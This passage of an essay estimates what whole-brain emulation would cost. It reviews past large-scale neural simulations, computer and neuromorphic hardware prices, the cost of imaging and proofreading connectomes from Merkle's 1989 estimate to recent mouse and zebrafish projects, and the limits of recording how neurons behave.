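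Izhikevich ran his whole network, but only for one simulated second. Acamedia describes the simulation as a benchmark for the resources such simulations need. It also calls it a simplified version of a smaller model, with the same anatomy but no learning. The wiring followed the general layout of mammalian cortex and thalamus. TCU 360, a student news outlet, reported that the run processed more than 10,000 terabytes of data. Twenty-seven ordinary computers couldn't have held that much in memory, so the program presumably regenerated the connections whenever it needed them.

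In 2012, IBM did a full run of a network with six times as many neurons as a human brain, but the network was designed for TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip that IBM was developing. In *human-scale neural network simulation*, a news item on the work, the researchers say they had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a smaller run from the same project, with 65 billion neurons and wiring based on the macaque brain, that was 388 times slower than real time.

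The 2013 run on the K computer tested the simulator and the machine. It ran a randomly wired network in full and took 40 minutes to simulate one second, according to Medical Design Briefs. Lu and colleagues give slightly larger figures: 1.86 billion neurons, 11.1 trillion synapses and 2,481 seconds.

Better software later made simulation much faster on the K computer, with the same hardware. In another run on their list, Igarashi and colleagues simulated 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses on 63,504 of its nodes, 322 times slower than real time. They connected neurons according to the distance between them. Each node simulated about 22 times as many synapse-seconds per second of computing as in the 2013 run. The list gives no firing rate for the 2013 run, so a difference in firing rates may account for some of the gain.

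The Fudan run simulated the full 86-billion-neuron network described earlier. For *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), the researchers scanned the brain of one of the paper's authors. The scans show only small cubes of tissue and can't show individual connections, so the researchers chose those at random. Neurons received an average of 1,000 inputs in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum.

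Multiplying those averages by the number of neurons in each region gives 23.9 trillion synapses, exactly half the published 47.8 trillion. The researchers may have counted each connection as two synapses, one for each of two types of receptor. If so, the network had about an eighth of the connections assumed here for a human brain.

Its speed depended only partly on how often the neurons fired. The slowdown factor was 65 when they fired 7 times a second and 119 when they fired 30 times. A linear extrapolation to one spike per second gives a slowdown of about 50, so most of the delay would remain even if the brain were much less active. Lu and colleagues used time steps of 1 millisecond, and over one simulated second the neurons' voltages drifted about 5% from those in a calculation with far shorter steps. Shorter steps would improve accuracy but slow the simulation further.

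The researchers also tuned the model to match the person's brain scans. The average correlation between simulated and measured signals was 0.93 when he was at rest, but fell to 0.53 across the brain while he rated pictures. Scans average the activity of hundreds of thousands of cortical neurons in each cube, so even a close match is weak evidence that single neurons behave correctly.

The mouse cortex simulation is much smaller but far more detailed. SciTechDaily reports that the team took the model's cells and wiring from the Allen Institute's databases. These combine data from many mice, so the model represents a typical mouse cortex rather than that of a particular mouse. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the full-scale run took no more than 32 seconds for each simulated second, whereas models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

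Arkhipov also thought that a macaque's whole brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit in Fugaku's memory. A macaque has about 670 times as many neurons as this model, so if computing time grew in proportion, the simulation would run around 20,000 times slower than real time. He stressed that running a large model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate.

JUPITER, a German supercomputer, is the only machine in the table whose network nobody had run. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, wrote that a team had shown it could run a network matching the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The technical paper, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), presents those numbers as an extrapolation. Its largest simulation had 230 million neurons,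 connected at random by 2.59 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo.

Golosio and colleagues estimated what larger machines could hold by having four processes each build their share of a much bigger network, without the rest of it. This tests whether the shares fit in memory and how long they take to build, but not how fast the whole network would run, because no spikes travel between them. The projection is therefore good evidence that the network would fit, but much weaker evidence about the cost of using it. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex says in Tangermann's article that researchers may manage simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain".

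CerebroSim, by contrast, ran at human size. Feng and colleagues used much the same method as the Fudan team, drawing the wiring at random from probabilities based on brain scans and leaving out learning at the synapses. They reported how efficiently the program ran but not how much brain time it simulated, so nobody can work out its cost per simulated hour from the paper.

Press accounts can be misleading about a simulation's size as well as about what was run. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* (2011) applied that percentage to about one billion neurons, which is 1.2% of the brain's 86 billion. One billion is close to 4.5% of the neurons in the cortex alone, by the higher published counts.

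Slow simulations also use a lot of electricity. The K computer drew 9.89 megawatts, according to Gizmodo's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity*. At that power, each simulated second used about 6,600 kilowatt-hours, or $660 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A simulated hour would have cost $2.4 million in electricity alone, for a network with 2% of the brain's neurons.

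### How much memory a synapse really takes

These runs also help to estimate how large a computer is needed. Dividing the hardware's total memory by the number of simulated synapses gives an upper limit on the memory used per synapse.

| Machine | Memory | Synapses | Bytes per synapse, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2013 | 1,327 terabytes | 10.4 trillion | 128 |
| Fudan, 2022 | 224 terabytes | 47.8 trillion | 5 |
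| Leonardo, 2025, per graphics processor | 64 gigabytes | 2.53 billion | 25 |
| LineShine, 2026, smallest configuration | 2,654 terabytes | 100 trillion | 27 |

The Fudan figure is so low because that simulator doesn't store information about each synapse individually, as Golosio and colleagues point out. The figures for Leonardo and LineShine are both about 25 bytes per synapse, although the two teams wrote their software for very different hardware. That is about twice the 12 bytes needed to store three variables per synapse. A working simulator also has to record where each connection goes and how long its signals take, and it needs spare memory while it builds the network.

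Programmers can avoid storing most of this if the wiring is random. Feng and colleagues tested a method that stores only the starting number for a random-number generator and recreates a neuron's connections each time it fires. On 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

An emulation can't use this trick, because its connections come from a map of a real brain and no short formula will reproduce them. Synapses that learn also have to be stored, because their strengths depend on what has happened to them. A brain-scale simulation may therefore run on a much cheaper machine than an emulation with the same number of neurons, so judging by the largest simulations on record can lead people to underestimate the cost of a computer for an emulation.

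### A human-scale machine at 2025 and 2026 prices

At 25 bytes each, 200 trillion synapses need 5,000 terabytes of memory. That much ordinary memory would cost about $50 million at $10 a gigabyte, but the processors also have to read it quickly. AI accelerators, the chips used in AI data centres, have very fast memory attached. If each has 192 gigabytes, the simulation needs about 26,000 of them.

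The prices below are round assumptions for 2025 and 2026, not quotations from a supplier:

- $40,000 for each accelerator, plus $20,000 for its share of the servers and network
- 2 kilowatts of power for each accelerator, including cooling
- $10 million per megawatt for the building and its power supply
- 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity

The hardware then costs $1.56 billion and the building $520 million, for a total of about $2.1 billion, or 2.4 cents per neuron. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is $47,500 an hour. Electricity for 52 megawatts adds $5,200 an hour, for a total of about $53,000 an hour, excluding staff.

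A large buyer could pay less, judging by government supercomputers. El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of memory, just enough for this simulation, and its contract was worth about $600 million when the US Department of Energy announced it in 2019. Spread over five years, the purchase and roughly 30 megawatts of power, at the same electricity price, come to about $17,000 an hour. The contract predates the boom in demand for AI chips, so a new order would probably cost more. A fair range for the purchase price of a computer that can run the spiking model is $600 million to $2.1 billion.

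The cost of a simulated hour is the machine's hourly cost multiplied by the slowdown factor. The 26,000 accelerators have far more arithmetic speed than the spiking model needs, so the delay comes from moving data. In real time, a simulated hour would cost $53,000 and a simulated year about $460 million. With the Fudan run's slowdown of 65, an hour would cost $3.4 million. The newer chips should be faster than Fudan's, but no run in the table that reported its speed came close to real time.

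A model with about 23 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron needs a thousand times as much arithmetic, 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but hardly any more memory, because the synapses still take up nearly all of it. Keeping the processors busy is difficult. The mouse cortex simulation sustained an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s on Fugaku, according to Feng and colleagues, less than 2% of that machine's peak. If the 26,000 new accelerators each have a peak of 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s and achieve 2% of it, they would run the heavier model 58 times slower than real time.

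| Case | Purchase price | Slowdown factor | Cost per simulated hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking model, no delay | $2.1 billion | 1 | $53,000 |
| Spiking model, as slow as the Fudan run | $2.1 billion | 65 | $3.4 million |
| Thousand times heavier, same machine | $2.1 billion | 58 | $3.0 million |
| Thousand times heavier, in real time | $120 billion | 1 | $3.0 million |

The heavier model looks no more expensive to run than the slow spiking model only because its rows include no delay other than arithmetic. If spike traffic slowed it as much as it slowed the Fudan run, the two delays could add up to a slowdown of more than 120 times, and a simulated hour on the smaller machine would cost about $6.5 million.

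The last two rows have the same hourly cost because they use the same number of accelerator-hours. A project can buy 1.5 million accelerators and finish in an hour, or buy 26,000 and wait 58 hours. Running the heavier model more slowly therefore cuts the purchase price by $118 billion without raising the cost of each simulated hour. The spiking model's machine can't be made smaller this way because it has to hold the synapses however slowly it runs, so any delay raises the cost of every simulated hour.

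All the figures for the heavier model depend on that 2%. If programmers could raise it to 20%, the real-time machine would cost $12 billion and a simulated hour about $300,000. The five-compartment model from the previous section needs about a fifth as much arithmetic. At 2%, it would take 325,000 accelerators and $26 billion to run in real time. That is within the range of the largest AI clusters, and Zanichelli and colleagues also concluded that such clusters could do it.

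Nobody could afford a real-time simulation at human scale with the mouse model's level of detail. The mouse model used about 2.6 × 10^10 operations per neuron for each simulated second, if its estimated speed held throughout the run. At that rate, the 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would need 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, even if simulating a human neuron took no more computation than simulating a mouse neuron. On the same assumptions, the machine would need 260 million accelerators and cost about $21 trillion. A $21 billion machine could run the simulation 1,000 times slower if it could hold the model, but each simulated day would take nearly three years.

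### What brain-like chips change

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate some features of the brain, are designed to reduce the time and energy spent moving data. An ordinary processor fetches its data from separate memory and sends messages in large packets. A neuromorphic chip typically keeps the synapses' data beside the circuits that use them, sends each spike as its own small message, and does little work when no spikes arrive. Lu and colleagues list several of these chips, including Loihi, from Intel, and SpiNNaker, which Furber's group built at Manchester, and say the chips are meant for real-time simulation at very low power.

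Neuromorphic chips have so far simulated the real wiring of only small brains. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) describes a simulation of the fruit fly's connectome on Intel's second-generation chip. A human brain has nearly four million times as many synapses as the fly's 54.5 million. Lu and colleagues doubted that neuromorphic systems were ready for a human-sized network, because the machines are too small and the brain's long-range connections are so uneven.

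Memory for synapses remains the main obstacle. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and it draws at most 2.6 kilowatts. Seventy-five of these machines would have enough neurons for a human brain, but simulating 200 trillion synapses would take about 1,560.

Together those machines would draw about 4 megawatts, compared with 52 for the accelerators. This would save less than $5,000 an hour, only about 9% of the accelerator machine's hourly cost, because most of that cost is the purchase price. Hala Point has no list price. To match $2.1 billion for the whole system, each one could cost at most about $1.3 million.

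The bigger saving would come from speed. If neuromorphic machines ran a human-sized spiking model in real time and an accelerator cluster ran it 65 times slower, the neuromorphic machines could cost dozens of times as much and still be cheaper per simulated hour. They would be a riskier purchase, though, because their circuits suit simple spiking neurons. If an emulation turned out to need detailed compartments or unusual learning rules, the owner might have to replace the chips, whereas an accelerator cluster would only need a change of program.

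## What mapping every neuron's connections costs

The computers priced so far could hold a human-sized network, but programmers would need a connectome to wire it like a real brain. If an untested combination of methods works, the images for a human connectome might cost only a few billion dollars. Turning those images into a correct wiring diagram would cost far more, from about a hundred billion dollars to tens of trillions at the rates researchers have achieved or claimed.

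### The steps and what drives their costs

Expansion microscopy is a newer alternative to cutting the brain into thin slices for an electron microscope. Technicians swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. Both methods produce a stack of images made of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

| Step | What happens | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|
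| Preserve | Technicians fix and stain the tissue | Volume of tissue |
| Slice | A machine cuts sections about 40 nanometres thick | Number of sections |
| Expand (instead of thin slicing) | A gel swells the tissue | Cube of the expansion factor |
| Image | Microscopes photograph everything | Number of voxels |
| Trace | Software follows each fibre from image to image | Voxels × operations per voxel |
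| Proofread | People correct the software's mistakes | Number of mistakes, and so length of fibre |
| Store | Computers keep the images and the map | Voxels for images, synapses for the map |

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes a machine that cuts brain tissue and collects over 4,000 sections a day, each about a square millimetre. One such machine would take 8.6 years to slice a mouse brain. With sections three millimetres square, 200 machines could slice a mouse brain in under two days, but slicing alone would still take them 11 years for a human brain. Every lost or damaged section also breaks the fibres that ran through it.

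Expanding the tissue avoids most of the slicing but creates more material to photograph. A human brain expanded 24-fold in each dimension would be over 3.5 metres long, and its volume would grow from 1.2 litres to nearly 17,000. At 4.5-fold, it would be only about 110 litres. Researchers still have no proper way to cut such tissue into blocks before or after it expands.

The resolution matters just as much. Halving the width of a voxel means eight times as many voxels to photograph, trace and store.

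Proofreaders correct places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or joined two neurons into one. The software has more chances to make these mistakes on a long, branching neuron, so the cost depends on the size of the neurons as well as their number.

### Merkle's 1989 estimate

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, concluded in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989) that mapping an entire human brain should cost less than $1 billion within one to two decades.

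He divided a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres into cubes, or voxels, 10 nanometres wide. He chose that width because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 100 nanometres across, and he reasoned that a ring is recognisable when its outline is a tenth as thick as its diameter. This gave 1.3 × 10^21 voxels.

The number of microscopes depended on the number of electrons needed per voxel. Electrons pass through tissue at random, so measuring a voxel's darkness to one part in 128 takes about 128², or 16,000, electrons. Merkle planned to cut sections a micrometre thick, which are easier to handle than thinner ones. He would photograph each section from 300 angles and have a computer reconstruct its interior, as in a medical CT scan. That tripled the dose to 48,000 electrons per voxel.

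For the whole brain this comes to 6.2 × 10^25 electrons, or about 10 million coulombs of charge. Delivering it in three years takes a total beam current of 0.1 amperes. The best microscopes supplied 0.1 milliamperes each, so he needed 1,000 of them.

| Item | Merkle's assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sections | 70,000 at $100 | $7 million |
| Electron microscopes | 1,000 at $500,000 | $500 million |
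| Camera chips | 81,000 at $100 | $8 million |
| Converters from analogue to digital signals | 270,000 at $200 | $54 million |
| Tape and drives for the finished map | 10^16 bytes | Up to $200 million |
| Image analysis at 1989 prices | 10,000 operations per voxel | $340 billion |
| The same analysis 20 years later | Computing 10,000 times cheaper | $34 million |

Without the image analysis, the total is about $770 million. Everything therefore depends on the last two rows.

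Merkle based his estimate for the analysis on a $406 chip that did 320 million simple operations a second. He allowed 1,000 operations per voxel to reconstruct the inside of each section. Finishing in three years would take 43 million chips costing $17 billion, which he doubled to $34 billion to cover circuit boards and other parts. Recognising the neurons was harder to cost, because nobody knew what computations it would take. From existing software and estimates of the work done by human vision, he judged 10,000 operations per voxel reasonable, which raised the total to $340 billion.

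Merkle then assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper every decade, which would bring the cost of the analysis down to $3.4 billion in 1999 and $34 million in 2009. By his figures, the whole project would have cost about $4.2 billion in 1999 and $800 million in 2009, so only the later date meets his target. His budget also leaves out salaries.

### Which of Merkle's assumptions held

His microscope price was still about right 35 years later. Collins and colleagues give about $500,000 for each of the fastest electron microscopes they compare, which matches his figure before adjusting for inflation, although the builders of those microscopes started from second-hand machines.

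No reported microscope has reached the speed Merkle assumed. Each of his would have had to photograph 100 million pixels every 2.4 milliseconds, or about 42 billion pixels a second. That is about 140 times the fastest reported rate, which is 0.3 billion according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a review of how brain research might help to make AI safer.

The large sections he imagined, 14 by 18 centimetres, did not appear either. He warned that costs would stay under control only if machines handled whole sheets. Cut into sections three millimetres square and 40 nanometres thick, a human brain makes 3.3 billion sections instead of his 70,000. At his figure of $100 each, they would cost $330 billion. Some researchers are now returning to thicker sections, which they image and then mill away layer by layer with an ion beam.

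The price of computing fell a lot, but more slowly than he expected. His forecast implies a price of about 13 cents for a billion operations per second in 2009. The AI Impacts price used earlier was still $3 in 2015, though for a more demanding kind of operation.

A bigger problem was the amount of computing. In 2023 Wellcome, a British research charity, published a costing for a mouse connectome. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) summarises it as $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons, or $1.6 million per cubic millimetre. Merkle's $340 billion is only $250,000 per cubic millimetre, at 1989 prices. Wellcome's figure may include more than computing, but a sixfold rise after three decades of falling computing prices suggests that tracing takes far more than 10,000 operations per voxel.

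Merkle's worst mistake was to leave out proofreading. He expected tracing to be fully automatic. As a first target, he proposed a cube of brain tissue 100 micrometres on a side, which he thought might take about a decade. Collins and colleagues describe an experiment some 35 years later in which Tavakoli and colleagues imaged almost exactly that volume of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. But people had to correct the tracing, and in 2024 fully automatic tracing was still not accurate enough.

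Merkle was optimistic that computers would eventually trace neurons because people could already do it by eye, though he admitted that this argument didn't establish when. He also pointed to a program that had reconstructed a bed of capillaries without help. This was weak evidence that a program could do the same for neurons, because the hollow inside of a capillary stands out clearly in an image, whereas nerve fibres are packed against one another.

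### The price per neuron since 1986

The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues puts the cost per neuron at $16,500 for the first worm connectome in 1986 and about $100 for recent zebrafish work, which implies that the cost has halved about every five years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey's materials, projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030.

The summary gives no method for that projection. To fall from $100 to $1 in five years, the price would have to halve every nine months, about seven times the historical pace. At the historical pace, it would reach $1 around 2060.

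The worm figure is for a complete map, but the zebrafish map was still unfinished in September 2025. Software had finished tracing the neurons, but people were still proofreading the result, so $100 per neuron can't be the final cost unless it includes an allowance for the remaining work. It may be spending divided by the number of neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) puts spending on the aligned zebrafish datasets at more than $10 million since 2019, which is over $100 for each of the fish's roughly 100,000 neurons. That money also paid for recordings of the neurons' activity.

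The cost depends even more on the animal. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $100 per neuron for small animals such as fruit flies and about $1,000 for rodents. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. Mineault and colleagues separately report that volunteers and staff spent 33 person-years checking the adult fly connectome. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 28 minutes for each of its 140,000 neurons, which agrees with the fly figure.

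Schons expects much lower prices once proofreading is nearly automatic. A fly map would then cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a dollar or two per neuron, and a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions, or a few dollars per neuron. The projected $1 may come from these estimates. They imply that a mouse neuron would cost hardly more to map than a fly neuron, although the mouse brain has 13 to 57 times as much tissue per neuron, depending on which published fly brain volume is right.

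### What a mouse brain would cost

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped them all. In the 2014 paper *Conneconomics*, Adam Marblestone and colleagues estimated that electron microscopes could image the whole brain for under $100 million, and that tracing the neurons' fibres through the images would be the main remaining expense. They thought an optical method might cost under $10 million if molecular labels at each synapse identified the two neurons it joined, because the fibres would then not need to be traced.

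According to Schons, Wellcome's 2023 report estimated that imaging for the tracing would cost $200 to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

Mineault and colleagues put the labour behind Wellcome's figure at 300,000 to a million person-years, or 9 to 29 hours per neuron. The cost works out to only $21,000 to $23,000 per person-year, so a project that paid American or European salaries would spend considerably more.

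We can roughly check Wellcome's range against the fly brain, which took 33 person-years to proofread. If proofreading time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, a mouse brain, which has 500 times as many, would take about 16,500 person-years. If it grows in proportion to brain volume, a mouse brain would take between 210,000 and 940,000 person-years, since published ratios of mouse to fly brain volume run from 6,500 to about 28,600. Wellcome's range is much closer to the volume-based estimate, which makes sense because mouse neurons are far longer than fly neurons.

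Newer methods could bring the total down to about $100 million. One of them, PRISM, developed by the non-profit E11 Bio, uses genetic methods to make each neuron produce a random combination of proteins. Technicians swell the tissue and stain it repeatedly, so that the combination shows up as a colour code. If a fibre fades out and reappears a little further on, matching colours suggest that the two pieces belong to the same neuron.

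With 18 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible codes, so about 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each code. This overlap may be tolerable because the software mostly has to distinguish a fibre from its neighbours, but a long fibre passes many neighbours, and some could share its code. E11 Bio planned to increase the number of codes and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year.

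Payne predicted at least a 100-fold reduction in cost and a complete mouse connectome within five years. He expected light microscopes to do the imaging for a tenth of the price and better software to make tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. Those savings would reduce the Wellcome figures he quotes to $30 million for imaging and between $8 million and $80 million for tracing. A total of $100 million would then leave at most $62 million for proofreading, which is less than a hundredth of Wellcome's lowest estimate for that work. Removing 95% of the proofreading would still leave $350 million to $1.05 billion of it to pay for.

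Another route is to make the software better at reading ordinary grey images. Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, uses a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognise what a real neuron looks like. For each possible join between two fragments, the network scores how plausible the result is. Schons says this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, so that an hour of it covers 67,200 cubic micrometres.

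If that rate refers to an hour of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about $150 million at $20 an hour. This reading fits Wellcome's estimate of 300,000 person-years for a mouse brain, which works out to 833 cubic micrometres an hour. The rate without PATHFINDER is nearly the same, at 840 (67,200 divided by 80). On this reading, proofreading alone would exceed the $100 million budget even if the whole 80-fold gain carried over from test data to an entire brain.

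Other evidence suggests that software can replace much of this labour. Collins and colleagues report that a program called RoboEM corrected tracing errors about as accurately as paid annotators, at 1/400 of the cost. Both still made mistakes, and they were compared on only one test dataset. Anyone planning to map a whole brain needs to know how many errors would remain after tracing, and how long people would take to find them.

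The $100 million figure also comes from people with an interest in it. Payne's post promotes E11 Bio's technology and invites partners to support its expansion. E11 Bio is a non-profit, so it stands to gain grants and influence rather than profits. Schons repeats the figure and argues for more investment in the field. Payne thanks Marblestone for feedback on his post, and Schons thanks both Payne and Marblestone. Todd Huffman, who co-wrote the comparison of imaging methods, appears on E11 Bio's team list, though the paper lists no competing interests. These ties don't make the estimate wrong, but several optimistic estimates from this small group are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

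Payne made his prediction before E11 Bio had published its methods in full or mapped a large volume. A US National Institutes of Health programme should provide a better test. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. If its teams publish how many hours of proofreading each cubic millimetre took and how many errors remained, outsiders can check the claimed savings.

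### Photographing a human brain

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. Collins and colleagues worked out how long one microscope of each type would take to image a human brain. The last column below shows the price of one microscope times the number needed to finish in five years.

| Method | Price of one microscope | Microscope-years | Microscopes to finish in five years |
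|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, automated (2020) | $250,000 | 3.6 million | $180 billion |
| Electron, 61 beams (2024) | $4 million | 1.05 million | $840 billion |
| Electron, deflected beam (2024) | $500,000 | 333,000 | $33 billion |
| Light sheet, 24-fold expansion (2019 design) | $120,000 | 545,000 | $13 billion |
| Light sheet, 24-fold expansion (2024 design) | $104,000 | 373,000 | $7.8 billion |
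| Light sheet that removes imaged layers, 4.5-fold expansion | $300,000 | 11,400 | $680 million |

Merkle allowed 3,000 microscope-years. The table's figure for the fastest electron microscope is over 100 times that, and it still looks too low because it seems to leave out most of the downtime. The team that built the microscope estimated that four of them, working 65% of the time, would take 37 days per cubic millimetre. At that rate, a human brain would need about 490,000 microscope-years.

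In the table, light-sheet microscopes with 24-fold expansion take about as long as the best electron microscope, and save money because the microscopes are cheaper. Only the last method is much faster, so the table gives little support to the common view that expansion is simply faster. Most of that method's speed advantage comes from expanding the tissue only 4.5-fold, which means the microscopes have to cover 91 times the original volume, compared with 13,824 times at 24-fold.

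Nobody has yet used that last combination. The experiment it is based on imaged tissue expanded 2-fold, which wasn't enough to reconstruct some dendrites (the input branches of neurons) and synapses. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would be enough and would leave the tissue intact.

An illustrative imaging budget for that method totals $3 to $6 billion, or 4 to 7 cents per neuron, excluding chemicals, buildings and maintenance. Technicians would divide the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre and spend two hours on each. This would occupy 1,200 people for a year and cost $120 million at $50 an hour. Microscopes would cost $680 million if the imaging takes five years, or $3.4 billion if it takes one. Disks for the raw images would add $2.3 billion.

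This budget doesn't allow for the colour codes that are supposed to make tracing cheap. PRISM relies on staining the same tissue several times, but the fast microscope dissolves each layer after photographing it. A slower method would have to image the tissue again in every round of staining. If each round showed four of the 18 proteins, it would take five rounds, and so five times the imaging time. The cheapest imaging may therefore not work with the cheapest tracing.

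The coloured proteins would also be harder to use in human brains. Neurons have to make these proteins themselves, so the genes for them must reach nearly all 86 billion neurons while the person is alive. Researchers can breed mice that carry the genes or inject the genes into them, but a human project would probably have to depend on software that traces unlabelled neurons.

### Tracing and proofreading a human brain

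Shapson-Coe and colleagues imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's tracing. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. At $20 an hour, wages would come to $6 trillion.

That average could be too low or too high. Most long fibres leave a block of one cubic millimetre, so the reviewers saw only part of many neurons, and whole ones would have taken longer. But most of the brain's neurons are tiny cerebellar cells, which should take less time than cortical ones.

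Other starting points give very different totals.

| Starting point | Method of scaling | Cost for a human brain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's mouse estimate | Brain volume | $20 to $59 trillion | Whole map |
| Wellcome's mouse proofreading | Number of neurons | $9 to $26 trillion | Proofreading |
| 3.5 hours per neuron | Number of neurons, $20 an hour | $6 trillion | Proofreading |
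| PATHFINDER's rate | Brain volume, $20 an hour | $360 billion | Proofreading |
| The claimed $100 million mouse map | Neurons or volume | $120 to $240 billion | Whole map |
| $1 per neuron | Number of neurons | $86 billion | Whole map |

Mineault and colleagues calculated the figure in the first row and compared it to two years of the United States' economic output. The figure in the second row is less than half as large because a human has only about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. Volume is probably the better guide to the cost of imaging. The cost of proofreading depends on the total length of the fibres, which neither volume nor neuron count captures exactly.

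Schons also estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000. Using the ratio of brain volumes instead would more than double that. Later maps would cost tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already be paid for. He guesses that by the late 2040s a first human emulation might cost only tens of billions in total. That is less than his estimate for the map alone at today's equipment prices, so his guess depends on those prices falling a lot. He says the total could easily be ten times higher.

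Collins and colleagues are more cautious about mapping a human brain than a mouse brain. They think electron microscopy is unlikely to produce a human map for a very long time. They think expansion microscopy might make one feasible in 25 to 50 years, but they are very uncertain about that estimate. They recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone makes a huge investment.

Cheaper imaging alone can't bring the work within budget. Even if the images were free, $1 billion would pay for two seconds of work per neuron, and experts needed 3.5 hours. Closing that gap would take a 6,000-fold reduction in time per neuron, while PATHFINDER's claimed gain is 80-fold.

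### Storing the images and the map

The raw images of a human brain would take up 205.7 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes) if each voxel is 18 nanometres wide and takes one byte. Collins and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost $2.26 billion at the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte. With Merkle's 10-nanometre voxels, there would be almost six times as much data, and the disks would cost about $13 billion.

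Published estimates of the cost of storing a mouse brain's data differ more than a thousandfold. Collins and colleagues give $942,700, while Payne, citing Wellcome, says cloud storage would cost more than $1 billion. Wellcome assumed about 500 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and Collins and colleagues assumed 86, which explains a factor of about six. Most of the remaining gap arises because the lower estimate is for buying disks once and the higher one is for renting space for years. At $20 per terabyte a month, 500 petabytes cost $120 million a year, or over $1 billion in nine years.

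Compressing the images could lower the cost of storing them. Collins and colleagues cite a method that compressed electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making the tracing noticeably worse. At that ratio, the human brain images would take up 1.6 exabytes, and the disks to hold them would cost about $18 million.

The finished map is tiny compared with the images. Merkle allowed 100 bits per synapse for its type, strength and connections. For 200 trillion synapses that is 2.5 petabytes, which would fit on disks costing about $27,500. He planned to analyse the images as they came off the microscopes and keep only the map. Payne also proposes processing images as they are captured. Keeping only the map saves a great deal of money if the tracing is reliable. But imaging destroys the brain, so once the images are deleted, nobody can check whether the software joined the wrong fibres.

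## What it takes to learn how each neuron behaves

Even with a perfect human connectome and a computer large enough to hold it, programmers can't start the simulation until they know whether each of the 200 trillion synapses excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and how strongly.

Two neurons that each have a synapse onto the other can behave in different ways even though the wiring diagram is the same. If both synapses excite, activity in one neuron spreads to the other and they switch on together. If both inhibit, whichever neuron fires first silences the other, and the pair works as a switch with two positions.

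The strength of a synapse matters as much as its sign. Suppose both synapses excite, and each trip around the loop multiplies the activity by w. After 20 trips, the activity is w^20 times its starting level, which is 12% if w is 0.9 and 6.7 times if w is 1.1. In the first case the signal dies out, and in the second it grows until the neurons can fire no faster. A circuit that holds a signal steady needs a w very close to 1, so an error of 10% in the measured strengths would ruin it. Real brains may correct such deviations, but a model does so only if somebody has worked out how and programmed it.

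### What the images leave out

The size of a synapse in an electron microscope image gives a rough idea of its strength. The images show little about which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors receive them, or which ion channels set the voltage at which it fires. They also don't show how synapses change with experience.

The best evidence that wiring isn't enough comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and colleagues used optogenetics, a genetic modification that lets light switch neurons on or off. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the connectome predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. These include neuropeptides, small signalling molecules of which the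 worm makes over 300. The worm may rely on them more heavily than mammals do, so the mismatch could be smaller in a human brain, but nobody has measured it.

### How much of each brain researchers have recorded

Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than hardware. Someone with enough money could buy the computer today but not the necessary recordings, as the largest ones made so far show.

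| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Neurons recorded at once | Measurements per second | Length of recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 (whole body) | About 150 | 1.7 | 16 minutes |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Over 70,000 | About 1 | 2 hours |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Upper third of the brain | 8 to 12 | Not stated |
| Mouse, widest coverage | 70 million | Up to 1 million | 2 | Not stated |
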